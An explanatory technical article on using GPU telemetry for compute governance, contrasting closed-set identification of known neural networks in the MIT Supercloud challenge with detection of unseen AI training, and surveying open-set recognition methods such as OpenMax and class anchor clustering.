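# Identifying known neural networks versus detecting unseen AI training from GPU telemetry

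## What is the difference between naming a known network and detecting AI training?

Developers train and run most large AI models on chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). GPU telemetry is a regular record of how busy a chip is, how much power and memory it uses, and how hot it is. On NVIDIA chips, a standard library called NVML supplies these readings without slowing the job down. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a monitor that reads nine NVML counters once a second. These counters don't expose the customer's code, data or model.

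Different programs load a GPU differently, so a classifier (software fitted to labelled examples that then labels new ones) can infer something about a job from telemetry alone. It usually works on windows, which are stretches of telemetry lasting seconds to minutes. A run is one complete execution of a job. It contains many windows and often spans many GPUs.

People use such classifiers for two tasks that are easy to confuse. The first, naming, is picking which neural network from a fixed list produced the telemetry. The second, training detection, is deciding whether a job of unknown origin is AI training, even if its model did not exist when the classifier was fitted. Researchers have largely solved naming on public supercomputer data. Rules on AI computing mostly require training detection, and most of the direct evidence on detection dates from 2026.

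Some of this evidence comes from sensors outside the chip, because an operator who controls the software could forge NVML readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around a GPU's power cable and sampled ten million times a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single slow meter on a whole facility's power supply.

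### What happens in a training step

A neural network can be treated here as a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, each consisting of a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update. The forward pass runs a batch of examples through the network to produce predictions and a loss, a single number for how wrong the predictions are. The backward pass works back from the loss to compute a gradient for each weight, which is how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The weight update uses the gradients to adjust the weights. When many GPUs share the work, they also have to exchange gradients or other partial results during each step, because each GPU handles only part of the data or part of the model.

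*A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (Braga, Kemme and colleagues, 2026) timed these phases on a server with four GPUs. For six language models of 0.3 to 8 billion weights, the forward pass took about 29–34% of the time, the backward pass 58–65%, and the weight update and exchange together 3–11%. That roughly fits the usual rule that a backward pass needs twice the arithmetic of a forward pass. By that rule, training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model over it. Image networks can behave quite differently. Two small ones, ShuffleNet and MobileNet, left the GPU waiting for data for up to 20% of the time, so training runs already vary a fair amount even when nobody is trying to hide them.

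The phases also draw different amounts of power. On a single GPU, Gargiulo and Kulp found that the weight update makes training stand out most. It appears as a brief, deep dip in the current, and they expect memory speed to limit it more than arithmetic does. In a large cluster, the dips line up because all the GPUs run each step in sync and stop computing at about the same moment. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) shows this for a 70-billion-weight Llama model training on eight linked machines, where power follows a square wave and drops regularly on all eight at once. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing out these swings, large clusters can shed 80–95% of their load within fractions of a second, every few seconds.

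Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs without changing its weights. Of the steps listed above, it includes only the forward pass. A language model that serves users first processes the whole prompt in a short burst of heavy arithmetic. It then generates its answer one token (roughly a word fragment) at a time, and memory speed limits how fast it can do so. Requests join and leave the batch continually, so Kimpson and colleagues model serving as power fluctuation with no fixed rhythm, although they had no measured traces to check that part of their model.

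Training can be hard to distinguish from running a model. Rahman and Tajdari measured the arithmetic intensity (calculations per byte moved from memory) of 286 set-ups that run a model without training it, deliberately picking difficult cases. Of these, 101 (35%) fell within the range typical of training. Prompt processing came especially close to training. A snapshot of how hard the chip is working is therefore not enough to tell them apart, and their classifier relies on how the readings change over time.

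### Why regulators want to know

Compute governance is the regulation of AI through the hardware it runs on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the standard case for it: big training runs need physical infrastructure that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and computation can be counted. Existing laws attach duties to training above a set amount of computation, but they rely on developers to report their own figures.

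Somebody else, such as a regulator, a treaty body or a cloud provider, would have to check those figures. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues for the cloud provider, which already records power use and network traffic to keep its service running but does not normally look at customers' code or data. Knowing only that the chips are busy would be of little use to a verifier. Rahman and Tajdari point to a proposed international agreement that would restrict or ban training above certain thresholds while allowing inference. Under such a rule, GPUs that comply while running inference could be in breach once they switch to training.

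### Four questions about one job

A verifier with telemetry from a single job could ask any of these:

- Which network on the list is this?
- Is it on the list at all?
- Is it AI training?
- Is it AI training above the regulated size?

Identifying which network on a list produced a job is called closed-set identification. The classifier scores every class on the list and outputs the best match. It assumes that one of them is right and cannot output "none of these". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. The classifier may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane happens to have a feature that separates the two. High confidence in a label is therefore poor evidence that the input belongs to any class on the list.

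Novelty detection decides only whether a job differs from everything seen so far. Open-set recognition combines novelty detection with naming. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines it as requiring a classifier to label the known classes correctly and also detect inputs from unknown ones. Camera forensics involves the same combined task, because an investigator wants to know which camera model took a photograph and whether that model is in the reference collection. *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification* (2019) distinguishes three errors: confusing two known models, rejecting a known one as unknown, and accepting an unknown one as known. It also warns that accuracy on the combined task tends to be lower than the separate scores for naming and rejecting would suggest.

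A training detector has to recognize training without necessarily naming the network. Because it must also cover models that do not exist yet, it cannot rely on a list of known ones. The classifier has to pick up something that training jobs share, such as traces of the backward pass or the weight update. Rahman and Tajdari, like Gargiulo and Kulp, split the decision in two, first separating AI from everything else and then training from inference.

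Heim and colleagues distinguish a workload's class from its size, and call estimating the size "compute accounting". A verifier can do some of this without classifying anything, because no single job can have used more computation than the customer's total. But a window of telemetry from one GPU does not show the size of the whole run. A working training detector will also flag small training jobs, which a data centre may well have permission to run.

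Four example jobs show the difference. The list of known networks is the 26 neural-network classes in the labelled part of the MIT Supercloud dataset, a public collection of supercomputer telemetry that *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes. The list includes ResNet, a family of image-recognition networks. We assume that the new language model is big enough for the regulation to apply and that the ResNet run is not.

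| Job | Closed-set label | On the list? | AI training? | Above regulated size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run of a listed ResNet | ResNet (correct) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training run of a new language model | A listed network (wrong) | No | Yes | Yes |
| New fluid-dynamics code | A listed network (wrong) | No | No | No |
| Language model serving users | A listed network (wrong) | No | No | No |

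Every labelled job in that dataset is a training run, so the closed-set classifier labels any job as a network in training, even a simulation of airflow over a wing. Used as a training detector, it would catch all training but also flag every other job. The two tasks have been confused in the policy literature. Heim and colleagues cite a result of 95% accuracy at telling apart AI workloads from ten model architectures, and add that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice. Ansari cites the same result as 95% accuracy "in identifying AI training", which the experiment could not have measured because it included only training jobs.

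### Why "unfamiliar" does not mean "training"

Knowing whether a workload is on the list of known networks isn't enough to tell whether it is AI training, or vice versa. The ResNet run and the new language model are both training, but only the ResNet run is on the list. The fluid-dynamics code, like the new language model, is not on the list, but it isn't training.

A job is familiar if the fitting data included jobs like it. A cloud provider that hosts chatbots would surely include serving jobs in its fitting data, and the fourth job in the table would then be familiar even though nothing on the chip had changed. The choice of fitting data doesn't affect whether a job updates a model's weights, which depends only on the job.

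A perfect novelty detector, one that never errs about what is on the list, would flag three of the four jobs, but only one of them is the target. It would pass the ResNet run. Passing that run is harmless here because it is small, but the detector would also pass a listed architecture that someone was training at a forbidden scale.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) provides the best experimental illustration of this difference. Kimpson fitted a novelty detector to the current that one GPU draws during permitted, declared work (idling, processing prompts and generating tokens). The detector had no examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including disguised training. It was also in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI, such as plain matrix multiplication, so an alarm did not distinguish training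 from other undeclared work. The results also depended on the fitting data. When Kimpson left out prompt processing, the detector flagged every window of it, even though it was legitimate work. When he made training 7% of the fitting data, the detector flagged no windows from a separate run of full fine-tuning (further training of all of an existing model's weights).

Hidden training, open training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so a higher score did not mean training was more likely. These results come from one small model on one GPU. The exact figures would presumably differ on other setups, but the pattern would probably hold because it follows from what the detector was fitted to.

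Novelty detection is the right tool when an agreement obliges the operator to declare every kind of work in advance. Any unfamiliar work then counts as an anomaly, and inspectors should look into each alarm. Kimpson has this kind of arrangement in mind. But unfamiliar work is normal for a provider that rents GPUs to thousands of customers, who run new code every day.

Training detectors make a different kind of mistake, flagging jobs that only resemble training. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, an ordinary computing loop with a training-like power cycle was classified as training every time. So was a job that ran complete training steps but discarded each update, though this is arguably as much a problem with the definition of training as with the detector.

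### How to count the errors

A confusion matrix is a table that counts jobs by their true type and the detector's output. The counts below are invented and compare two detectors, a decent training detector and the perfect novelty detector from above, on 1,000 jobs. Of these jobs, 100 are training runs to which the regulation applies. Sixty of those training runs and 300 of the other jobs are of listed types.

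| Actual job | Training detector: flagged | Training detector: not flagged | Novelty detector: flagged | Novelty detector: not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (100) | 95 | 5 | 40 | 60 |
| Not training (900) | 18 | 882 | 600 | 300 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of training jobs that a detector flags. It is 95% for the training detector and 40% for the novelty detector. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-training jobs that a detector flags, which is 2% for the training detector and 67% for the novelty detector. Precision is the share of flagged jobs that are training. It is 95 out of 113 (84%) for the training detector and 40 out of 640 (about 6%) for the novelty detector, even though the novelty detector made no errors at its own task. The base rate is the share of all monitored jobs that are training of the regulated kind, which is 10% in this example.

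Accuracy, the share of all jobs that a detector classifies correctly, is less useful because a detector that never flagged anything would still score 90%. The training detector scores 97.7%.

Precision depends heavily on the share of jobs that are training, so published values are hard to apply to a real data centre. Rahman and Tajdari report a detection rate of 98.9%, a false-alarm rate of 3.1% and a precision of 97.4% on ordinary, undisguised jobs. But 867 of the 1,404 runs in their full collection were training. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision would be lower wherever training is rarer.

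The unit of counting also matters. Rahman and Tajdari classify individual windows, and a long run contains many of them, each a chance to detect training or raise a false alarm. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows look wrong, and he reports alarms per hour. A false-alarm rate per window differs from a rate per run, and a verifier who has to send inspectors will care mainly about the number of alarms per week.

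## What does a high score on naming known networks show?

The best-known test of naming networks is the MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge, which Tang and colleagues launched in 2022. Policy papers still quote results from it, and Tang and colleagues describe the data in enough detail to work out what the scores mean.

### The task

The data come from TX-Gaia, a supercomputer at MIT with 224 GPU machines, each with two NVIDIA V100 chips. The organisers ran well-known neural networks on it and labelled each job by hand with the network's name. They divided these 3,430 labelled jobs, which cover ten families of networks, into 26 classes. Six of the classes are ResNets that differ in version or number of layers.

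The classes are uneven. U-Net, an image network, makes up nine classes and 42% of the jobs. The four graph neural networks, a type often used on molecules, have 131 jobs in total, or under 4%, so a classifier could get nearly all of them wrong and lose only a few points. Still, always naming the largest class, which has 243 jobs, would be right only about 7% of the time if each job counted once.

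Each GPU logged seven readings about nine times a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, free memory, used memory, chip temperature, memory temperature and power draw. Tang and colleagues took one minute from each GPU's log to make a record, a table of 540 rows and 7 columns. They released seven versions of the dataset: one with the first minute of every log, one with the middle minute, and five with a random minute. In each version, 80% of the records are for fitting the classifier and 20% for testing it.

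The score is accuracy on the test records. Mistaking VGG16 for VGG19, which are two depths of the same image network, lowers the score as much as mistaking it for a language model. Tang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the score for naming the right family could be much higher.

### From 3,780 readings to 28 numbers

A record contains 540 × 7 = 3,780 readings, which is a lot for a classifier that has only about 14,000 records to learn from. Tang and colleagues got most of their best results by first reducing each record to 28 numbers:

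1. They standardised the readings (subtracted the average and divided by the typical spread), so that watts, degrees and megabytes were on comparable scales.
2. They treated the record as a matrix $M$ with 540 rows and 7 columns and computed $M^\top M$, which has 7 rows and 7 columns. To get the entry for two sensors, one multiplies their readings at each moment and adds up the 540 products.
3. The entry for power and temperature equals the one for temperature and power, so about half of the 49 entries are duplicates. They kept the 7 on the diagonal and the 21 above it.

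Suppose two sensors are read at three moments, giving standardised utilisation readings of 1, 0 and −1 and power readings of 2, −1 and −1. Multiplying utilisation by power at each moment and adding the products gives 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. Doing the same for utilisation with itself gives 2, and for power with itself gives 6. These three numbers replace the six readings and measure how strongly each sensor varies and whether the two rise and fall together.

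$M^\top M$, which Tang and colleagues call a covariance matrix, is strictly one only if each sensor's readings average zero within the minute. They probably standardised the readings across all jobs rather than within each one. If so, the 28 numbers also reflect how high a job's power or memory use was overall.

Shuffling the 540 rows of $M$ would leave all 28 summary numbers unchanged, so a classifier that uses them can't be relying on the regular cycle of training steps. It has to use the levels of the readings and how they vary together. Tang and colleagues found that the three numbers most useful to one of their classifiers included the variance of GPU utilisation and the variance of power draw. They list the third as the covariance between GPU and CPU utilisation, but none of the seven sensors measures the CPU, so they may have meant memory utilisation.

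### The scores

A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, performed best overall. Tang and colleagues also tried support vector machines, which draw boundaries between classes, and LSTMs, neural networks that process the readings in order. As an alternative to the 28 numbers, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses the 3,780 readings into the combinations that vary most.

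| Method | First minute | Middle minute | Random minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 28 numbers | 81.8% | 93.0% | 90.0–90.9% |
| Random forest, PCA | 83.2% | 89.8% | 85.6–86.7% |
| Support vector machine, 28 numbers | 67.2% | 73.2% | 70.6–71.7% |
| Support vector machine, PCA | 82.1% | 80.8% | 75.3–76.8% |
| LSTM (simplest version), all readings | 82.6% | 92.1% | 90.8% |

The LSTM figures are probably a little too high, because Tang and colleagues report the best accuracy each network reached during fitting. They also ran the LSTMs on only one of the five random datasets. Larger networks that combined an LSTM with image-style filters often did much worse, and one reached only 64% accuracy on the first minute.

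Most methods did poorly on the first minute of a job, which is a problem for anyone who wants to identify a job soon after it starts. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs spend this time loading and preparing data, which looks much the same whatever the network is.

The challenge's target was 95% accuracy, according to *Taking a magnifying glass to data center operations* (MIT News, 2022). Within months, the best classifiers in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) scored 95% or slightly more. Weiss and colleagues divided each GPU's whole log into 100 or 1,000 equal stretches (with 100, six minutes each for a ten-hour job) and took the average or the spread of each sensor's readings in every stretch. Their result is probably the 95% that Heim and colleagues, and later Ansari, quote in their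 work on compute governance.

Weiss and colleagues describe this as a gain of five points, measured against the 90% they got from a single stretch in the middle of each job. It is about two points above the 93% that Tang and colleagues had already reached. The method needs the complete log, so it can only classify finished jobs. Weiss and colleagues list earlier classification as future work.

Nobody appears to have published a better score on the MIT task in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent result is for WAVE, a monitoring system by Xu and colleagues (2026). According to Rahman and Tajdari, WAVE identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy but makes them take 13 to 54 times as long to run.

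### GPUs from one job on both sides of the test

A job on TX-Gaia can use many GPUs, and each GPU adds its own record with the same label. The first-minute dataset has 18,238 records, more than five per labelled job on average. GPUs that share a training job usually run the same network in step with the same settings, so their records can look nearly identical. If some of these records are in the fitting data and others are in the test data, the classifier can score well by recognising the job without having learned what is typical of the network, a problem called leakage.

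The follow-up almost certainly had records from the same job in both its fitting data and its test data. Weiss and colleagues split their 19,481 records with a standard routine, StratifiedShuffleSplit, that keeps the mix of classes the same on both sides but ignores which job a record came from. There are only 3,430 jobs, so at most 3,429 records can be the only one from their job. At least 82% of the records therefore share a job with another record. Each of those other records had about an 80% chance of ending up in the fitting data, so on average at least roughly 66% of the test records shared a job with a record in the fitting data. The real share is probably higher, because the average job had between five and six records.

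Tang and colleagues don't explain how they split their records, and they never mention keeping records from the same job together. Their counts suggest that they split jobs up. In all seven datasets, the test set is exactly a fifth of the records, rounded up (3,648 out of 18,238, for example). If they had assigned whole jobs with several records each, they would have been unlikely to get that exact number even once, let alone seven times. The files they describe contain readings and network names but no job numbers, so other researchers can't easily redo the split from them alone.

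Both sets of scores therefore probably overestimate accuracy on new jobs. The size of the overestimate is unclear, and measuring it would require refitting the classifiers on data split by job. Leakage may also have affected which method scored highest, because methods that memorise individual jobs benefit from it.

Rahman and Tajdari guard against this by keeping all windows from a run on the same side of the split. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) describes another challenge from the programme behind the MIT one, in which participants detect tornadoes in weather radar using data splits designed to minimise leakage. Splitting the Supercloud data by job would be harder for the rarest networks. PNA, a graph network, has only 27 jobs, which would leave five or six for testing. Even a clean split would only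 test new runs of the same 26 networks from the same period, so it would not measure accuracy on jobs from later months.

### What the names are good for

Weiss and colleagues say the dataset is meant to improve cluster operations, and apart from the leakage, the challenge is a sensible test for that purpose. It was never meant for arms control. According to MIT News, TX-Gaia's users had to pick their own processors, largely by guesswork, and some requested the newest GPUs for work that would have run just as well on cheaper chips. An operator who can recognise a job can suggest better hardware and may save energy. If the jobs are mostly familiar and a wrong name leads only to a bad suggestion, an error rate of 5 or 10% is tolerable.

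*Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) still uses the data in this way, to study the power demand of the whole cluster. The GPUs drew 31 kilowatts on average, but their demand could change by as much as 28 kilowatts within five minutes. Jobs longer than a day, which raise the load for a long time, accounted for 70% of the GPU time. Knowing what kind of job has just started would presumably help forecast demand, although the scores for the first minute are the weakest.

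MIT News also mentions spotting hardware faults and unauthorised use. If a user has registered a job as ResNet but its telemetry looks like that of BERT, a language model, the operator has a reason to investigate. Checking for such a mismatch comes closest to what a verifier does, but it works only if the operator knows which network to expect.

The scores are also mildly encouraging for training detection. A minute of readings from one GPU is enough to tell 26 networks apart most of the time, and leakage is unlikely to explain all of that accuracy. Telemetry clearly contains a lot of information about a job, but the challenge can't show whether that includes what a training detector needs.

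### No examples of anything but training

Every labelled Supercloud job is AI training, so there are no other labelled jobs from which to calculate a false-alarm rate. The detection rate is automatically 100% and therefore meaningless.

The rest of the dataset doesn't help much. It covers more than two million jobs, which surely include plenty of work other than AI training, since anyone at MIT could submit jobs. But these jobs have no labels, so one couldn't check the classifier's answers on them. Tang and colleagues planned to add labelled scientific programs, but three years later Prothmann and colleagues still mention labelled jobs only in connection with AI.

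The lack of other jobs also affects what the classifier learns. Fitting favours readings that differ between the 26 classes. A trace shared by all 26 networks, such as a dip in power at each weight update, would not help tell them apart, so fitting would not push the classifier to use it. A training detector needs these shared traces, so a classifier that names networks well may not have learned most of what detection requires.

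Rahman and Tajdari cite the challenge as evidence that monitors can tell machine learning from other computing, but it can't show this because its labelled data contain no other computing. Their own data include 352 runs of inference and 185 runs of other kinds, including physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs, so they can report a false-alarm rate.

The tornado data are a good model here too, because they include storms without tornadoes, some of which look like tornadoes on radar. For a training detector, the equivalent would be inference that looks like training, especially the processing of long prompts. A detector tested only against idle chips and video rendering could have a low false-alarm rate and still be of little use to a cloud provider that hosts chatbots.

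### Why the classifier always gives a name

The reason why a closed-set classifier can't answer "none of these" is easiest to see in the LSTM, whose last layer produces one score for each class, $z_1$ to $z_{26}$. A function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_{26}}}$$

Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities of the 26 listed networks add up to 1, so no probability is left for anything outside the list.

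Softmax can give one network a high probability even when none of them fits well. Suppose, for illustration, that a real ResNet50 job scores 10 for ResNet50 and 5 for each of the other 25 classes. The probability of ResNet50 is then $1/(1 + 25e^{-5})$, or about 86%. If a fluid-dynamics program scores −2 for ResNet50 and −7 for everything else, all of its scores are 12 points lower, but ResNet50 is still 5 points ahead, so its probability is again 86%. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probability doesn't show that every score was low. If all 26 scores were equal, each network would get about 4%, and the software would still print one of the names.

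The random forest has the same limitation. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the 28 numbers, such as whether the power figure is above some threshold, and every path through the tree ends at one or more of the 26 names. Suppose a forest has 250 trees, the most that Tang and colleagues tried, and each tree casts one vote. For the fluid-dynamics program, 95 trees might vote for a version of U-Net and 60 for VGG16, with the other 95 votes scattered. The forest would then label the program as U-Net with 38% of the vote. In principle, a name could win outright with only 11 votes.

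None of this lowers the score in the challenge, because the test contains no jobs from outside the list. In practice, a weak vote like this one would be a useful warning, and some methods for rejecting unfamiliar jobs start from that idea. But most of the trees can also vote for the same name when a job is unlike anything in the fitting data, because a threshold only separates higher values from lower ones. If a job's power swings ten times as widely as any labelled job's, it falls on the same side of every power-variance threshold as the labelled jobs with the widest swings, and most of the trees may give it the name of one of those jobs.

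## How can a classifier answer "none of these"?

A classifier can answer "none of these" if it has a rejection rule as well as a list of names. Most such rules compute a score for how well a job fits the list and reject the job if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The methods differ in how they compute the score, and each works only if unknown jobs differ from known ones in a particular way. Most of the research is on photographs, so much of the evidence in this section comes from images.

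### The risk of labelling empty space

Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition. They started from the support vector machine, which in its simplest form draws a flat boundary between two classes. Everything on one side gets the same label, however far it is from any example in the fitting data. They call the region far from the examples open space. A classifier has no good basis for using a known label there, and open-space risk measures how much it does so anyway:

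$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier accepts $x$ as the known class and 0 elsewhere. $S_O$ is a large ball that contains all the examples of the class, and $O$ is the open space, the part of the ball far from any example. The risk is the share of the accepted region that lies in $O$.

Suppose every BERT job in the fitting data draws between 200 and 250 watts, on a chip that can draw up to 400. A classifier that labels everything above 200 watts as BERT accepts a 200-watt range, 150 watts of which are open space, so its risk is 75%. Adding an upper limit at 260 watts cuts the accepted range to 60 watts and the risk to 10/60, or 17%. Scheirer and colleagues' method, the 1-vs-set machine, similarly adds a second flat boundary on the far side of the class.

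An even narrower range would reduce the risk to zero, but the classifier would reject any new BERT run that drew slightly more power than the old ones. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the $f$ that minimises $R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ is the error on the fitting data and $\lambda_r$ is its weight.

Telemetry has a small advantage over many other kinds of data because its open space is finite. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, and every chip has a power limit. But with seven sensors, or the 28 summary numbers from the MIT challenge, most possible combinations of values are probably still far from any labelled job.

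### How to score a rejection rule

Suppose a rule gives every job a familiarity score. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen known job $K$ scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown job $U$, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s(K) > s(U)) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s(K) = s(U))$$

If four known jobs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 and two unknown jobs score 0.6 and 0.3, the known job scores higher in seven of the eight known-unknown pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods but of limited help to an operator who has to choose a threshold.

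Many papers therefore also report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, or FPR95. This is the share of non-targets that a rule flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of targets. For a training detector, it would be the share of non-training jobs flagged when the detector flags 95% of training jobs. Open-set papers usually treat the known classes as the target, so their FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs that the classifier accepts as known when it accepts 95% of the known ones. Random scores give an FPR95 of 95%, so 60% is better than chance, though not by much.

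Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how hard the task is, called openness:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\,N_{\text{fit}}}{N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}}}}$$

$N_{\text{fit}}$ is the number of classes in the fitting data, $N_{\text{target}}$ is the number the classifier has to recognise, and $N_{\text{test}}$ is the number that appear in the test, known or not. If the test adds 200 unseen kinds of job to the 26 networks of the MIT challenge, $N_{\text{fit}}$ and $N_{\text{target}}$ are 26 and $N_{\text{test}}$ is 226. Openness is $1 - \sqrt{52/252}$, or 54.6%. It would be 0% if there were no unseen classes.

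Openness depends only on the number of classes, which seems to matter much less than how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) tested networks that recognise 1,000 kinds of object from ImageNet, a large photo collection, on two sets of 1,000 unseen kinds. Openness is 18.4% for both sets, but AUROC was 5 to 6 points lower on the set that resembled the known objects more closely. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unseen kinds, which raises openness to 59.2%, lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. For a telemetry classifier, 200 unfamiliar physics codes may well be easier to reject than one new language model that loads the chip much as BERT does.

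### A threshold on the top probability

The simplest rule rejects a job if its highest softmax probability is below some threshold, such as 50%. This depends on the classifier spreading the probability over several names when the job is unknown.

Li and colleagues show that this assumption fails for both known and unseen inputs. Known inputs can also spread the probability across several classes. Many ImageNet photographs contain several of the listed objects, and scores of this kind separated them from photographs of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. The MIT classes would probably cause a similar problem, because six of them are versions of ResNet. A ResNet job might get 30% for one version and most of the rest for the other five. The rule would then reject it even though the classifier had identified the right family. Adding up the probabilities within each family before applying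 the threshold would fix this problem.

A classifier can also give a high probability to a single name when the input is unknown. Li and colleagues tested 14 image networks with four scores based on the last layer, including the top softmax probability, and the average FPR95 was over 60%. Results on text were worse. BART, a language model trained to judge how two sentences relate, was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. Its FPR95 was above 95% on one unfamiliar dataset and above 92% on another, about what random scores would achieve.

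A common variant applies the threshold to the highest raw score, or logit, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This would distinguish the ResNet50 job from the fluid-dynamics program in the earlier example, since both got 86% but their top raw scores were 10 and −2. Vaze and colleagues recommend the variant, citing earlier findings that unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker signals inside the network. But ordinary fitting doesn't guarantee weaker signals for unfamiliar inputs, and a job far from all the fitting data can get a very high raw score.

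### A far-away job in two dimensions

Consider an invented classifier with two readings, standardised power draw $x_1$ and standardised memory use $x_2$. It knows two networks. Jobs running network A cluster around the point (1, 0) and jobs running network B around (−1, 0), and no job in the fitting data is more than 1.2 from its centre. The classifier might learn the raw scores $z_A = 2x_1$ and $z_B = -2x_1$, which ignore memory because memory doesn't help to tell A from B. The probability of A is then

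$$p_A = \frac{e^{2x_1}}{e^{2x_1} + e^{-2x_1}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4x_1}}$$

A job at (4, 4) uses far more power and memory than anything in the fitting data. The classifier assigns it a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-16})$, or more than 99.9999%, of being A, compared with 98.2% for a typical A job. Its raw score is also higher than a typical A job's. But its distance from the centre of A is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so a rule that rejects everything more than 1.5 from the nearest centre would reject it.

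| Job | Position | Top probability | Top raw score | Distance to nearest centre | Rule: probability at least 90% | Rule: distance at most 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical A job | (1, 0) | 98.2% | 2 | 0 | Accept | Accept |
| Far-away job | (4, 4) | Over 99.9999% | 8 | 5 | Accept | Reject |
| Job halfway between A and B | (0, 0) | 50% | 0 | 1 | Reject | Accept |
| New network similar to A | (1.2, 0.3) | 99.2% | 2.4 | 0.36 | Accept | Accept |

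The distance rule isn't always better. It accepts the job halfway between the two clusters, which the probability rule rejects. Both rules accept the new network that behaves almost exactly like A. No rule based on only these two readings could reject that network without also rejecting real A jobs with the same values.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, built distance into the last layer of a neural network. Their method, OpenMax, replaces softmax in a network that someone has already fitted. With 26 known classes it would work like this:

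1. For each class, take the fitting examples that the network labels correctly and average their raw scores. This gives 26 centres, each consisting of 26 numbers.
2. Measure how far each of these examples is from the centre of its class, and keep the largest distances. Bendale and Boult kept 20 per class.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to these distances. This gives a function $F_j(d)$ that is near 0 if a distance $d$ is normal for class $j$ and near 1 if it is unusually large.
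4. For a new job, take the $\alpha$ classes with the highest raw scores $v_j$, and move part of each score to an added "unknown" class, numbered 0:

$$\hat{v}_j = v_j\,(1 - r_j F_j(d_j)), \qquad \hat{v}_0 = \sum_j v_j\, r_j F_j(d_j)$$

5. Apply softmax to all 27 scores. Reject the job if "unknown" wins or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The factor $r_j$ is $(\alpha - i)/\alpha$ for the class with the $i$-th highest score, and 0 for classes outside the top $\alpha$. The formula printed in the paper appears to have $F_j$ the wrong way round, because it would leave the scores of the most distant inputs unchanged. The version above is the one Bendale and Boult evidently intended.

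Suppose there are three classes and a job gets raw scores of 8, 2 and 1. Softmax gives the top class 99.7%. Let $\alpha$ be 3, and let the job be far enough from the centres of the top two classes that $F_j$ is 0.9 for both. The three scores fall to 3.2, 1.4 and 1, and the "unknown" class gets the 5.4 they lost. After softmax, "unknown" has about 88%.

OpenMax assumes that the raw scores for each known class form one compact cluster and that unknown inputs fall outside every cluster. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that it can fail when an unknown class, such as a new species of shark, is closely related to a known one. They also suggest tuning its settings on a sample of unknown images, so the method still requires a guess about what unknown inputs look like.

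Their test had 80,000 images: 50,000 from known classes, 15,000 from unseen classes and 15,000 "fooling" images. Fooling images are patterns that look like nothing in particular but are designed to get a confident label from a network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best softmax threshold, about 4% of the total. Much of this gain may have come from the fooling images. In *Class Anchor Clustering*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021) compiled results on six standard benchmarks without fooling images. OpenMax's AUROC was within two points of the plain softmax threshold's on all six, and slightly lower on two.

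### Class anchor clustering

Miller and colleagues blame the way networks are usually fitted. The standard loss (the number that fitting is meant to reduce) depends only on the differences between raw scores, so the scores within a class can spread widely, leaving OpenMax without tight clusters to measure distances from.

Class anchor clustering changes the loss. It assigns each class a fixed anchor, a point with 10 in that class's position and 0 in all the others. Let $d_j$ be the distance from an example's raw scores to the anchor of class $j$. If the example really belongs to class $y$, its loss is

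$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{\,d_y - d_j}\Big) + \lambda\, d_y$$

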